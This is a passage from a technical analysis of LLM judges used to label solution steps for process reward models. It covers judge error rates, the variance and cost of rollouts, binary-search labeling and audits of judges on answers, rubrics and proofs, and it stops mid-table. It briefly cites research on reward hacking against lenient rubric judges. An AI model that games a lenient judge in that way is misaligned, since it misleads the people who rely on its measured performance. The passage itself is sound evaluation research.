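| Persuasive flawed step | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.68 |

The flawed step gets the higher expected label. Its majority label also tends to be positive, although it should be negative. With the other numbers held fixed, the reversal happens whenever α for the flawed step exceeds one third, so it doesn't require an extreme judge.

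More rollouts don't fix this, because they only make the estimate of q more precise. With eight rollouts per step, the flawed step gets the higher soft label 56% of the time, the sound step gets it 25% of the time, and the two tie otherwise. With 100 rollouts per step, the flawed step gets the higher label about 92% of the time.

The numbers in this example are invented, and knowing how common such reversals are would require measuring α and β for individual prefixes. But there is good evidence that judges' error rates vary with what they are judging. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), accuracy was about 96% overall but between 62% and 66% on ambiguous items, depending on the prompt. The error rates of unit tests vary too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a test suite that separated right programs from wrong ones on average, yet close to half of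 the reward it wrongly gave went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks.

The same problem can reverse the ranking of two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's J was 0.09 on the answers of Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on those of Qwen 2.5 7B. In this comparison, correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates made a truly positive difference in accuracy appear confidently negative. Two steps in a solution are in some respects more alike than two models, but step labels are based on far fewer verdicts, and nobody calibrates the judge separately for each step.

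MAHALO shows a version of the problem inside a step-labeling system. The judge's overall error rates imply a majority cut-off of about 0.45, which is close to ideal. But the judge was stricter on solutions from the base model, which probably wrote the rollouts. Depending on how many of the 13 wrong approvals were for those solutions, α for them was between 0 and 0.36, β between 0.28 and 0.48, and the cut-off between 0.70 and 0.90. The samples are small, but even 0.70 is far from 0.45.

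The choice of completer can matter as much as the choice of judge. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong results from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one, so α rose from 0.32 to 0.83. At 0.83, even a prefix that never leads to a correct result would nearly always get a positive majority label. A stronger completer would give an exact checker more successes to count, but its mistakes, though fewer, could be harder for a judge to notice.

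### Asking more judges

Collecting more verdicts on each rollout can help where more rollouts don't, provided the judge's mistakes on a given text are close to random. If a randomly chosen judge wrongly accepts each bad rollout 40% of the time, a majority of nine independent verdicts is wrong only 27% of the time. But if that rate is 60%, the majority is wrong 73% of the time. Voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely, so it would raise α for the kind of persuasive step that causes trouble.

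Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tested eight model judges on answers written by Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, which contains competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one verdict with a majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, so J, the difference between the two rates, barely changed. On GPQA, which contains hard science questions, voting clearly helped. The same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%.

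Average error rates also poorly predicted how much extra verdicts would help. Iyengar used pooled rates to predict the gain on GPQA from nine verdicts instead of one, with 64 candidate answers per question. The prediction was 10.0 percentage points, but the actual gain was 4.8. Keeping each question's answers and verdict rates together gave a prediction of 4.6. The judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question, which pooled rates don't capture. Predictions of label quality from a judge's average α and β could be wrong for the same reason.

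### When the judge penalizes a repaired mistake

A judge that reads the whole solution can also pull the label toward step correctness. Suppose a strong completer repairs "9 × 15 = 125" in 90% of rollouts, so v is 0.9, and the correct version of the step has the same v. An exact checker would give both steps the same expected label.

A judge that reads the whole solution has α = β = 0.10 after the correct step, which gives q = 0.82. After the slip, it rejects 80% of the repaired solutions because the wrong line is still on the page. With β = 0.80 and α = 0.10, q is only 0.19. The judge's labels are now much worse estimates of v, but they reflect step correctness better than the exact checker's labels do.

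Whether such a rejection is an error therefore depends on what counts as acceptable. If an acceptable result must contain no mistakes, even repaired ones, then every prefix containing a mistake has v = 0. The rollouts then add little, because the judge is in effect checking the same prefix eight times.

The penalty also spreads to later steps. The step in which the completer writes "9 × 15 is actually 135" has the slip in its prefix, so it gets a low label even though it corrects the slip. This does no harm to a PRM that only has to find the first error, but a PRM that guides a model while it works would learn to discourage corrections.

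The label for a flawed prefix moves toward step correctness if the judge detects the flaw, which raises β for that prefix, and away from it if the flaw misleads the judge, which raises α. The same judge could do both, penalizing an obvious arithmetic slip and approving a subtle misuse of a theorem. The judge seems more likely to be misled when errors are hard to see, which is also when a label would be most useful.

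### The limits of resampling

The trouble with hard labels has a close relative in work on getting better answers from a model by sampling until a checker approves one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that no amount of computing power can overcome a checker's false positives. For a fixed problem, every accepted sample has the same chance of being correct, however many rejected samples came before it. In the notation used for step labels, that chance is

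(1 − β)v / (α + Jv)

With v = 0.1, α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, a third of accepted results are bad, regardless of how many attempts the model makes.

Iyengar gives the exact formula for N attempts when the system picks at random among the accepted results. The chance of ending with a correct one is

[(1 − β)v / q] × [1 − (1 − q)^N]

The second factor equals the chance of a positive hard label. The hard label records that the judge accepted at least one result, but it does not reflect the first factor, the chance that the accepted result should have been accepted. As N grows, the chance of a positive label approaches 1, but the first factor does not change. Soft labels have this limit only when α varies across prefixes, because a constant α adds the same amount to every prefix's expected label.

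Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on programming problems, with the original unit tests as the checker and much larger test suites as the truth. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they compared, even with no penalty for computation. Easy problems were solved early, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where false positives were more likely. In their model of Llama 3.1 8B, which uses measured rates, 58% of problems are easy. After one rejection, the chance that a problem is easy falls to 17%. An accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy problem and 37% on a hard one. Extra rollouts for the hard label are wasted on hopeless prefixes in the same way.

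They also found that weaker models produce more false positives, in the sense that a larger share of their passing programs are wrong. Iyengar measured α, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found on the same kind of data that it rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because a strong model writes few wrong programs, so they can make up a smaller share of its passing programs even when more of them pass. At Iyengar's rates, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and all correct programs passed, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong and about 3% of the strong model's. For step labels, α is the relevant number because a hopeless prefix produces only wrong results.

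Later work has made the limit more precise. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) estimated the long-run benefit of resampling from a single round of verification and compared it with real resampling for 144 solver-verifier pairs. The estimates matched the real results considerably better at ten attempts than at three, as expected for a long-run limit. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also accounts for the generator, showing how its coverage of good answers and the verifier's errors together determine how far a method falls short of the best possible one.

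*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful extension for step labels. It considers judges that give grades, so the user can choose the cut-off. Each cut-off has its own α and β, and together these form the judge's ROC curve, which plots how often the judge accepts good results against how often it accepts bad ones. The paper proves that for a given problem, the accuracy of resampling depends only on this curve and on how often the generator is right. If the cut-off rises with the number of samples, accuracy eventually depends on how steep the curve is near zero, meaning how many good results the judge still accepts when it accepts almost no bad ones.

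A stricter cut-off can also make the hard label useful, and more rollouts then help if the cut-off rises with them. When approvals are rare, a prefix's chance of a positive label is roughly Nq, so the contrast between a promising prefix and a hopeless one depends on the ratio (1 − β)/α. Suppose a stricter cut-off changes the judge from α = 0.05 and β = 0.10 to α = 0.005 and β = 0.60. The judge then rejects most good results, but the ratio rises from 18 to 80. With 32 rollouts, a prefix with v = 0.25 gets a positive label 97% of the time and a hopeless one 15% of the time, compared with 100% and 81% before.

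Raising the cut-off helps only if the judge's top grades are reliable. If the judge gives full marks to persuasive mistakes, a higher cut-off removes good results as fast as bad ones and the ratio stops improving. Performance at a loose cut-off doesn't show whether the top grades are reliable. Dorner and colleagues prove that results from a few samples are generally compatible with very different results from many. In their experiments on school mathematics, a small and a large Qwen3 judge did equally well with few samples but diverged as sampling increased. The error rate therefore has to be measured at the strict cut-off, which takes a lot of human grading. In a test with 80 unacceptable results, as in the 200-result example, a judge with α = 0.005 would have a two in three chance of making no false-positive errors.

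## Variance and cost

Each label is computed from only a few rollouts, so it is noisy even when the judge's error rates are the same for every prefix. If the judge accepts a rollout with probability q, the soft label from N independent rollouts has variance q(1 − q)/N. With q = 0.5 and N = 8, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. The label for such a step is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 in 29% of cases.

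Suppose two steps have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. With an exact checker, the difference between their labels has variance (0.24 + 0.24)/N. For the true gap of 0.2 to equal two standard errors, we need

0.2 = 2√(0.48/N), which gives N = 48

So telling these steps apart takes about 50 rollouts per step. A judge with J = 0.5 shrinks the gap to 0.1. If its two error rates are equal, the approval rates are 0.55 and 0.45, and the same calculation gives N = 198. When approval rates are near one half, the required number grows roughly as 1/J². At J = 0.09, which Fiedler measured for one judge on one model's answers, each step would need about 6,000 rollouts.

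With only eight rollouts, mistakes are common:

| | Better step gets the higher label | Tie | Worse step gets the higher label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| Judge, J = 0.5 | 56% | 18% | 26% |

Most real gaps are probably smaller than 0.2. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) estimated success rates throughout mathematics solutions and found that most steps hardly changed the chance of a correct answer.

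These numbers matter most to someone who reads individual labels, for example to find the weak step in a solution. A PRM fits the average label of similar prefixes, so much of the sampling noise cancels in training. Labeling many prefixes with few rollouts each can therefore make sense. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for benchmark averages, where grading more items reduces the variance from differences between items, while repeating the judge calls reduces only the noise in the calls.

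### Correcting for known error rates

If we know α and β, we can undo their effect on the average label. Solving q = α + Jv for v gives the standard correction:

v̂ = (q̂ − α)/J

Here q̂ is the soft label and v̂ is the estimated success rate. Lee and colleagues trace the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. With α = 0.25 and J = 0.65, five approvals out of eight give v̂ = (0.625 − 0.25)/0.65 = 0.58.

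Dividing by J multiplies the variance by 1/J², which is 2.4 for this judge and 4 for one with J = 0.5. The gaps between step scores and the standard deviation of the noise both grow by a factor of 1/J, so the correction doesn't make steps easier to tell apart. It restores the scale, which helps if a system uses a fixed threshold or multiplies step scores together.

The extra noise is most noticeable for hopeless prefixes, which an exact checker always labels zero. With this judge and eight rollouts, their corrected labels have a standard error of 0.24 and fall below zero 37% of the time. Rounding negative labels up to zero would raise the average for hopeless prefixes to 0.09. It is probably better to train a PRM on the raw labels and correct its scores afterwards, since training averages out some of the noise.

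In practice, α and β are themselves estimates. If people grade n_bad unacceptable and n_good acceptable results, the variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/N + (1 − v)²α(1 − α)/n_bad + v²β(1 − β)/n_good] / J²

For the judge in the 200-result example, with 80 unacceptable and 120 acceptable results, the two extra terms raise the standard error only from 0.269 to 0.272 at v = 0.5 and N = 8. But every label shares the same calibration error, so more rollouts can't reduce it. For hopeless prefixes, this error has a standard error of 0.07, so all their corrected labels could be 0.1 too high at once.

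Lee and colleagues suggest grading a small pilot sample, such as ten acceptable and ten unacceptable results, and then grading more of the kind whose error rate contributes more uncertainty. For prefixes with v = 0.25 and this judge, the best split under the formula is about four unacceptable results for every acceptable one.

Very small samples can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often models recommended titles missing from a catalog. For the film catalog, the sample contained only three missing titles, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. A low J is also a problem, because the correction divides by the estimate of J. Fiedler warns that the correction then becomes unstable and its intervals can widen sharply.

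### More rollouts or more judge calls

Some of the noise comes from which rollouts the completer happens to write, and some from the judge changing its verdict on the same text. Let q_i be the probability that the judge accepts rollout i. The variance of a single verdict then splits into two parts:

q(1 − q) = V_roll + V_judge

V_roll is the variance of q_i across rollouts, and V_judge is the average of q_i(1 − q_i). *RAR^2* (2026) uses this split to find grading criteria that produce stable differences between responses. With one verdict per response, we see only the total variance, so measuring V_judge requires calling the judge repeatedly on the same text.

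If the judge grades each of N rollouts m times, the average has variance (V_roll + V_judge/m)/N. Let c_r be the cost of a rollout and c_j the cost of a judge call. A budget C then pays for N = C/(c_r + m·c_j) rollouts, and the variance becomes

(c_r + m·c_j)(V_roll + V_judge/m)/C

Minimizing this over m gives

m = √((c_r/c_j) × (V_judge/V_roll))

Because m must be a whole number, one call is at least as good as two whenever the product under the root is 2 or less. One call is also enough when the judge always gives the same completion the same grade, since V_judge is then zero.

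Two studies give a sense of the range. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified each of 774 agent runs eight times, and a single verdict matched its own majority 97.7% of the time. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of deliberately similar answers 50 times, and 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. Applied to yes-or-no grading, these rates would put V_judge at no more than about 0.02 and 0.12. At q = 0.5, the best number of calls is then:

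| Cost of a rollout | Steady judge (2.3% disagreement) | Unsteady judge (13.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a judge call | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times a judge call | 1 | 3 |
| 50 times a judge call | 2 | 7 |

Even where repeated judge calls help, the gain can be modest. For the unsteady judge at a cost ratio of 10, three calls per rollout reduce the variance by 19% compared with one call per rollout on the same budget.

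Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 calls on average to match the 50-call verdict with 95% probability. That target suits cases where a single verdict has to be reliable, but a step label averages over many rollouts, so it can tolerate unstable verdicts on each one. The same caveat applies to *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), which found that picking the best of several solutions usually took at least 32 verifications per solution to work well. In that study, a verifier trained on GPT-4o's explanations performed similarly to a prompted one with up to 16 times less compute, so improving the judge may help more than repeating calls.

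The compute a judge call takes, relative to a completion, depends heavily on whether the judge reasons before it answers. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) counts N(1 + M) long generations when a reasoning verifier checks each of N solutions M times, which treats a check as taking the same compute as a solution. At that ratio, one call is best even for the unsteady judge.

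### Repeated calls do not remove systematic errors

Grading one rollout repeatedly gives a better estimate of q_i, the judge's chance of accepting it. If the judge accepts a misleading essay 90% of the time, a hundred calls will give an approval rate near 0.9, even though the essay should fail. Averaging removes V_judge but leaves the expected label at α + Jv.

A judge's consistency is weak evidence of its accuracy. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 but chose the answer in one position well over half the time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge gave identical scores in two runs. Its reliability was 1.000, but a terrible judge that repeated its scores would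 have had the same reliability. Varying the wording of the scoring instructions was more informative.

Running the judge at temperature zero, which makes its output nearly deterministic, doesn't reduce the noise in a label either. A judge that would accept a rollout 60% of the time may now always accept it. The verdict is more repeatable, but with one call per rollout the label's variance is still q(1 − q)/N, where q may differ under the new setting.

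Rotating between different judges can help with errors that they don't share. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) split the variance of benchmark scores into parts for the question, the generated answer, the judge and a remainder. With one answer per question and one judge, differences between judges made up over 94% of the variance on a conversation benchmark. They recommend generating a new answer for every judge call and rotating through five judges. At five calls per question, this lowered the variance by roughly 27% to 40% compared with choosing judges at random.

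For step labels, four judges could each grade two of a step's eight rollouts, at no extra cost if the judges' prices are equal. One judge's bias toward a particular phrase would then affect only a quarter of the verdicts. Splitting each step's rollouts evenly is better than assigning judges at random, which would give some steps more lenient judges than others.

### Correlated errors and the effective number of rollouts

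If the judge's errors on rollouts from the same prefix have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent errors. The effective number of rollouts is

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Rollouts N | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 32 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.9 |

As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.53 it never reaches two.

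If the completer samples each rollout separately and the judge grades each in a separate call, the verdicts for any given prefix are independent. Errors are still correlated across the whole data set because the error rate α differs between prefixes. With an average α of 0.25, a correlation of ρ = 0.53 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32 in α between prefixes, which more rollouts can't average out.

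The figure of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from Xin (2026), *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*. A small model wrote eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems, and rule-based programs checked them against the known answers. Eight answers to the same problem carried about as much information about the programs' errors as 1.7 independent ones. Correlations between errors were close to zero for simple formatting differences, such as units, and as high as 0.69 for answers containing square roots.

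Applying this number to a model judge's labels would require further evidence. Xin studied rule-based verifiers, which fail on particular answer formats, while a model judge might fail on particular arguments. Xin also notes that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. The calculation used the verifiers' verdicts and the known answers but not the study's human correctness labels, so it isn't clear how well it separates a verifier's mistake from a wrong answer.

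Correlation also affects which results to choose for human grading. At ρ = 0.53, 80 unacceptable results from ten prefixes, eight from each, would give only about as much information as 17 independent results. Taking one result from each of 80 prefixes avoids this loss with the same amount of grading.

### The bill for one solution

A solution with ten steps and eight rollouts per step needs 80 completions and 80 judgments. Later completions are shorter, because a rollout from step 8 has only two steps left to write. If every finished solution has ten steps, the completer writes 360 steps, equivalent to 36 full solutions, but a judge that reads each solution in full reads 800 steps.

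Suppose each judgment involves 1,000 tokens of input and a very short verdict. In April 2026, the judges in Norman and colleagues' study cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens. At those prices, labeling 10,000 solutions would cost between $120 and $4,000 for the judge alone. A judge with J = 0.5 needs 200 rollouts per step to separate success rates of 0.4 and 0.6, which would raise the judging cost to between $3,000 and $100,000. A judge that writes out its reasoning would cost more.

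Human grading is far more expensive. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts human evaluation at $5 per judgment. At that price, grading 200 results to estimate α and β costs $1,000, while grading all 800,000 rollouts would cost $4 million.

Sampling the completions can also take a lot of computing time. Sun and colleagues needed about 260 hours on four A100 graphics processors, or 1,040 processor-hours, to build their mathematics training set, Epic50k, even though they had exact answers to check against and used a search that skipped many of the steps.

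### Binary search for the first error

Most of the 80 completions are unnecessary if the only goal is to find the first error. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which finds that error by binary search. The method samples eight completions from the middle of a solution. If any succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If all fail, it searches the first half. It repeats this until one step remains.

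For a solution with M steps and k rollouts per probe, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM. A ten-step solution takes at most four probes, so with k = 8 it needs at most 32 completions and 32 judgments instead of 80 of each.

Luo and colleagues also store the rollouts in a tree and search them for further errors. With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million data points, while the step-by-step method produced 200,000. They divide solutions into about 16 pieces, so binary search needs 4 probes instead of 16. That is only a fourfold saving, so most of the 75-fold gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts. Data points from one tree share much of their text, so 75 times as many labels provide less than 75 times as much information.

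The search assumes that the checker makes no mistakes, and false approvals are especially damaging. Suppose a solution has 16 steps, the first error is at step 7, and the completer never repairs it. The search should probe steps 8, 4, 6 and 7. The probes at steps 8 and 7 include the error, so all eight of their rollouts should fail.

With α = 0.05, the judge rejects all eight rollouts with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66, so it gets both probes right only 0.66² = 44% of the time. If it approves even one rollout at step 8, the search moves to steps 9–16 and does not return to the earlier steps, so the method treats the first eight steps as correct, including the one with the error. When each step has its own rollouts, a false approval makes only one label wrong.

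If the error is equally likely to be at any of the 16 steps and the judge never rejects all the rollouts from a sound prefix, the search finds the right step 48% of the time. With α = 0.25, it succeeds 9% of the time.

Requiring two approvals instead of one takes no extra samples and, at α = 0.05, raises the chance of reading both faulty probes correctly from 44% to 89%. It also causes more false alarms on hard problems. With β = 0.10, a sound prefix with v = 0.25 fails the two-approval test 34% of the time, compared with 9% under the original rule.

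A judge would weaken two other parts of OmegaPRM. Luo and colleagues ran 32 rollouts on each problem and dropped problems with no correct answers or no wrong ones. With α = 0.05, an impossible problem would get at least one approval 81% of the time and usually pass the filter. The method also prioritizes failed rollouts from promising prefixes, since these contain avoidable mistakes. If v = 0.95 and β = 0.10, two thirds of the rollouts that the judge rejects are acceptable, so the search would often look for an error that isn't there.

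With only a few rollouts per step, the first error can be misplaced even when the checker is exact, because a correct prefix on a hard problem may get no successes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that an estimate of zero could be followed by a clearly higher success rate at a later step, so the lowest estimate was a poor guide to where a solution had failed.

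### Getting more from each rollout

*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) grows a tree of solutions and computes each shared prefix only once, so the number of tokens rises more slowly than the number of finished solutions. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) estimates the value of a prefix by averaging the rewards of all finished solutions below it. Each verdict then counts toward every step on its path, which reduces the number of judge calls but also lets a wrong verdict affect the estimates for all those steps.

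*GraphPO* (2026) merges steps that mean the same thing and pools their rollouts. This can give lower variance than separate estimates if the merged steps are equivalent. With a language model as judge, the steps also have to be equally persuasive, since the judge's error rate could differ between two wordings of the same argument.

In *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the soft label has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate based on those N rollouts alone. Their method, ComMCS, takes a weighted average of the current step's label and the next step's. In simulation, this made eight rollouts about as precise as ten. Training on the adjusted labels raised the accuracy of choosing among 32 solutions from 23.6% to 25.8% with one model on a set of 500 competition problems, but accuracy stayed at 29.0% with another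 model.

ComMCS is unbiased when averaged over the next steps the completer might write, but for a particular solution it can make the drop in the labels at an error less sharp. If a sound step with v = 0.875 comes before an erroneous step with v = 0.25, giving the erroneous step a weight of 0.1 lowers the sound step's expected label to 0.81. With a judge, the method reduces the noise around q but does not change the difference between q and v.

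*ReST-RL* (2025) replaces full rollouts with a model that predicts the value of the next partial solution. Its proof of lower variance assumes that the model's errors average to zero. This assumption would fail for a value model trained on a biased judge's verdicts.

Giving uncertain steps more rollouts can also help, as *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) does in building a mathematics data set. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* gives the next judge call to the item whose variance divided by its number of calls so far is highest. *BRIAR* (2026) skips branches of a tree whose rollouts have all succeeded or all failed.

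These savings shrink when the judge is noisy. If a prefix has no chance of success, an exact checker rejects every rollout from it, so the verdicts have no variance. With a noisy judge at α = 0.25, the variance of a verdict on such a rollout is 0.19, three quarters of the maximum of 0.25, so an adaptive method would keep sampling rollouts from the prefix.

### When extra rollouts pay for themselves

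VinePPO is the best evidence that rollouts can be worth their cost in training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, trains a second network to predict the value of each partial solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced its predictions with the average result of K fresh rollouts from each step. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, accuracy rose with K:

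| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 18.1% |
| VinePPO, K = 1 | 19.9% |
| VinePPO, K = 3 | 21.2% |
| VinePPO, K = 9 | 23.0% |

Each round of training with VinePPO took up to 5 times as long as with PPO for this model, and up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO needed fewer rounds, so overall it reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times faster with the small model and 1.51 times faster with the large one. Even a single rollout per step worked better than PPO's value network. An estimate from one rollout is extremely noisy but unbiased, and the noise averages out over many updates.

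The timings assume that checking an answer takes almost no time, so calling a judge for every rollout would reduce or eliminate the time saved. With a judge, the estimates would also be unbiased for q instead of v, and more updates would not average out the difference.

The noise would probably increase too. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated each step's true value from 256 rollouts and found that VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of that value 70% to 90% of the time. Nine rollouts can't get that close at v = 0.5, where the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9. Many of the steps must therefore have had success rates near 0 or 1, where an exact checker has almost no sampling noise. With a judge that has α = β = 0.10, a nine-rollout label for a hopeless prefix would be within 0.05 of its own expected value only 39% of the time.

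## How often, and in which direction, model judges err

A judge's error rates can't be estimated from its verdicts alone. The verdicts estimate q, but q = α + Jv also depends on v, so a lenient judge paired with a weak completer can produce the same approval rate as a strict judge paired with a strong one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning has the same problem. Wrongly accepted answers generally can't be detected from what is observed during training, so someone has to check a sample for correctness.

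Researchers have checked model judges on final answers, rubric grades and written proofs. Most of the judges they tested are too lenient, but changing the prompt can make a judge too strict. Error rates also depend on how hard the problem is and which model wrote the answer.

### Final answers

According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues tested a rule-based program and a language model on MATH-500, the competition problems that Iyengar also used. The reward model in the last row of the table, which Gupta and Joshi take from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), tends to err in the opposite direction. These two models are the lenient and strict judges from the majority-label examples.

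| Grader | α | β | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, partly corrupted solutions | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

On MATH-500, the language model accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones more often than the program did. Iyengar's eight judges were even more lenient, accepting about half of the wrong answers. So there is little reason to use a judge where a program works. But programs do much worse on general-science questions, where they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers, according to Gupta and Joshi. A judge with J = 0.50 would be competitive there.

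The 2.0% for AceMath-7B-RM is probably too low, because the wrong solutions in that test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than the mistakes models actually make. A reward model also outputs a score instead of a verdict, so whether it tends to accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones depends on where the user sets the cut-off.

Gupta and Joshi also collect evidence that superficial features of an answer can sway some judges, and that larger judges aren't reliably more resistant. Error rates measured on ordinary answers don't capture this weakness.

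### Rubrics in medicine and science

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five judges apply rubrics. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions, and each judge decided which criteria the answers met, such as mentioning a particular side effect. The paper scored these decisions against the majority vote of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

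| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly denied | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call these figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but they are shares of all verdicts, since in every row they add up to 100% with the share of verdicts that agreed with the panel. They are therefore lower bounds on α and β. If the panel had rejected half of the science criteria, GPT-4o-mini's α would be about 40% and its β about 9%.

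Qwen3-30B-A3B is clearly lenient, since its α in medicine is at least 37%. The direction is less certain for the best three judges. GPT-5 wrongly credited slightly more medical criteria than it wrongly denied, but its α and β would be almost equal if the panel rejected 60% of the criteria.

In science, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 75.8% of criteria, the same rate at which MAHALO's engagement judge agreed with people. More than four fifths of GPT-4o-mini's errors were wrong approvals, so MAHALO's agreement rate alone doesn't justify assuming that its judge's errors are equally common in both directions.

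The panel is also an imperfect standard. Compared with human graders, its members scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages performance on met and unmet criteria. A judge that agrees with the panel 92% of the time may agree with people less often.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 cases from their training runs in which a judge wrongly gave credit, and then grouped the explanations. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge filled in something missing from the answer, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the required claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

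A prefix could easily lead to mistakes like these. For example, the paragraph being labeled might name a drug but omit the dose when the criterion requires both. Unless the completer adds the dose later, the judge has to grade the same half-met criterion in all eight rollouts.

Some cases remain hard to judge even with a fine-grained rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that Pan and colleagues tested 18 judges on the harder half of disputed rubric items. Balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, which corresponds to a J between 0.11 and 0.70.

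### Written proofs

Grading proofs is probably the closest audited task to step labeling with a judge, because the judge has to read a long argument in which any line may be wrong. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 people with olympiad experience graded over 5,000 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 matched it 61.4%. Two people grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time.

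This makes the best judges look about as good as people, but the figure doesn't separate α from β, and high accuracy on this test is easier to get than it looks. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that marks a proof as right only if the text contains a certain section divider and the problem doesn't mention a triangle. It scored 65%, more than GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs tended to use that divider.

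Point scores show whether a judge is too strict or too generous. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces *ProofBench*, a set of 435 proofs that experts graded from 0 to 7. Without a reference solution or a marking scheme, all six model judges were too generous, by 0.9 points on average for OpenAI's o3 and by 2.6 for GPT-4o. With a marking scheme, the average error ranged from 0.4 points too strict to 1.0 too generous. A reference solution alone helped less, and DeepSeek-R1 was still 2.5 points too generous.

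The marking schemes also improved the judges' ranking of proofs, so they did more than lower every score by the same amount. The experts graded with the same schemes, so part of the gain may come from showing the judges which standard the experts applied.

Mahdavi and colleagues counted proofs that scored 6 or 7 points in *ProofBench* as correct and the rest as flawed. They tested several judge prompts on 429 of the proofs, taking the majority of five calls as each verdict. They report precision and recall, and for one judge also accuracy. These figures imply that about 94 of the 429 proofs were correct and 335 were flawed, which is enough to calculate both error rates.

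| Judge and prompt | α | β | J | Majority cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary prompt | 40% | 9% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-30B, strict prompt | 5% | 44% | 0.51 | 0.89 |
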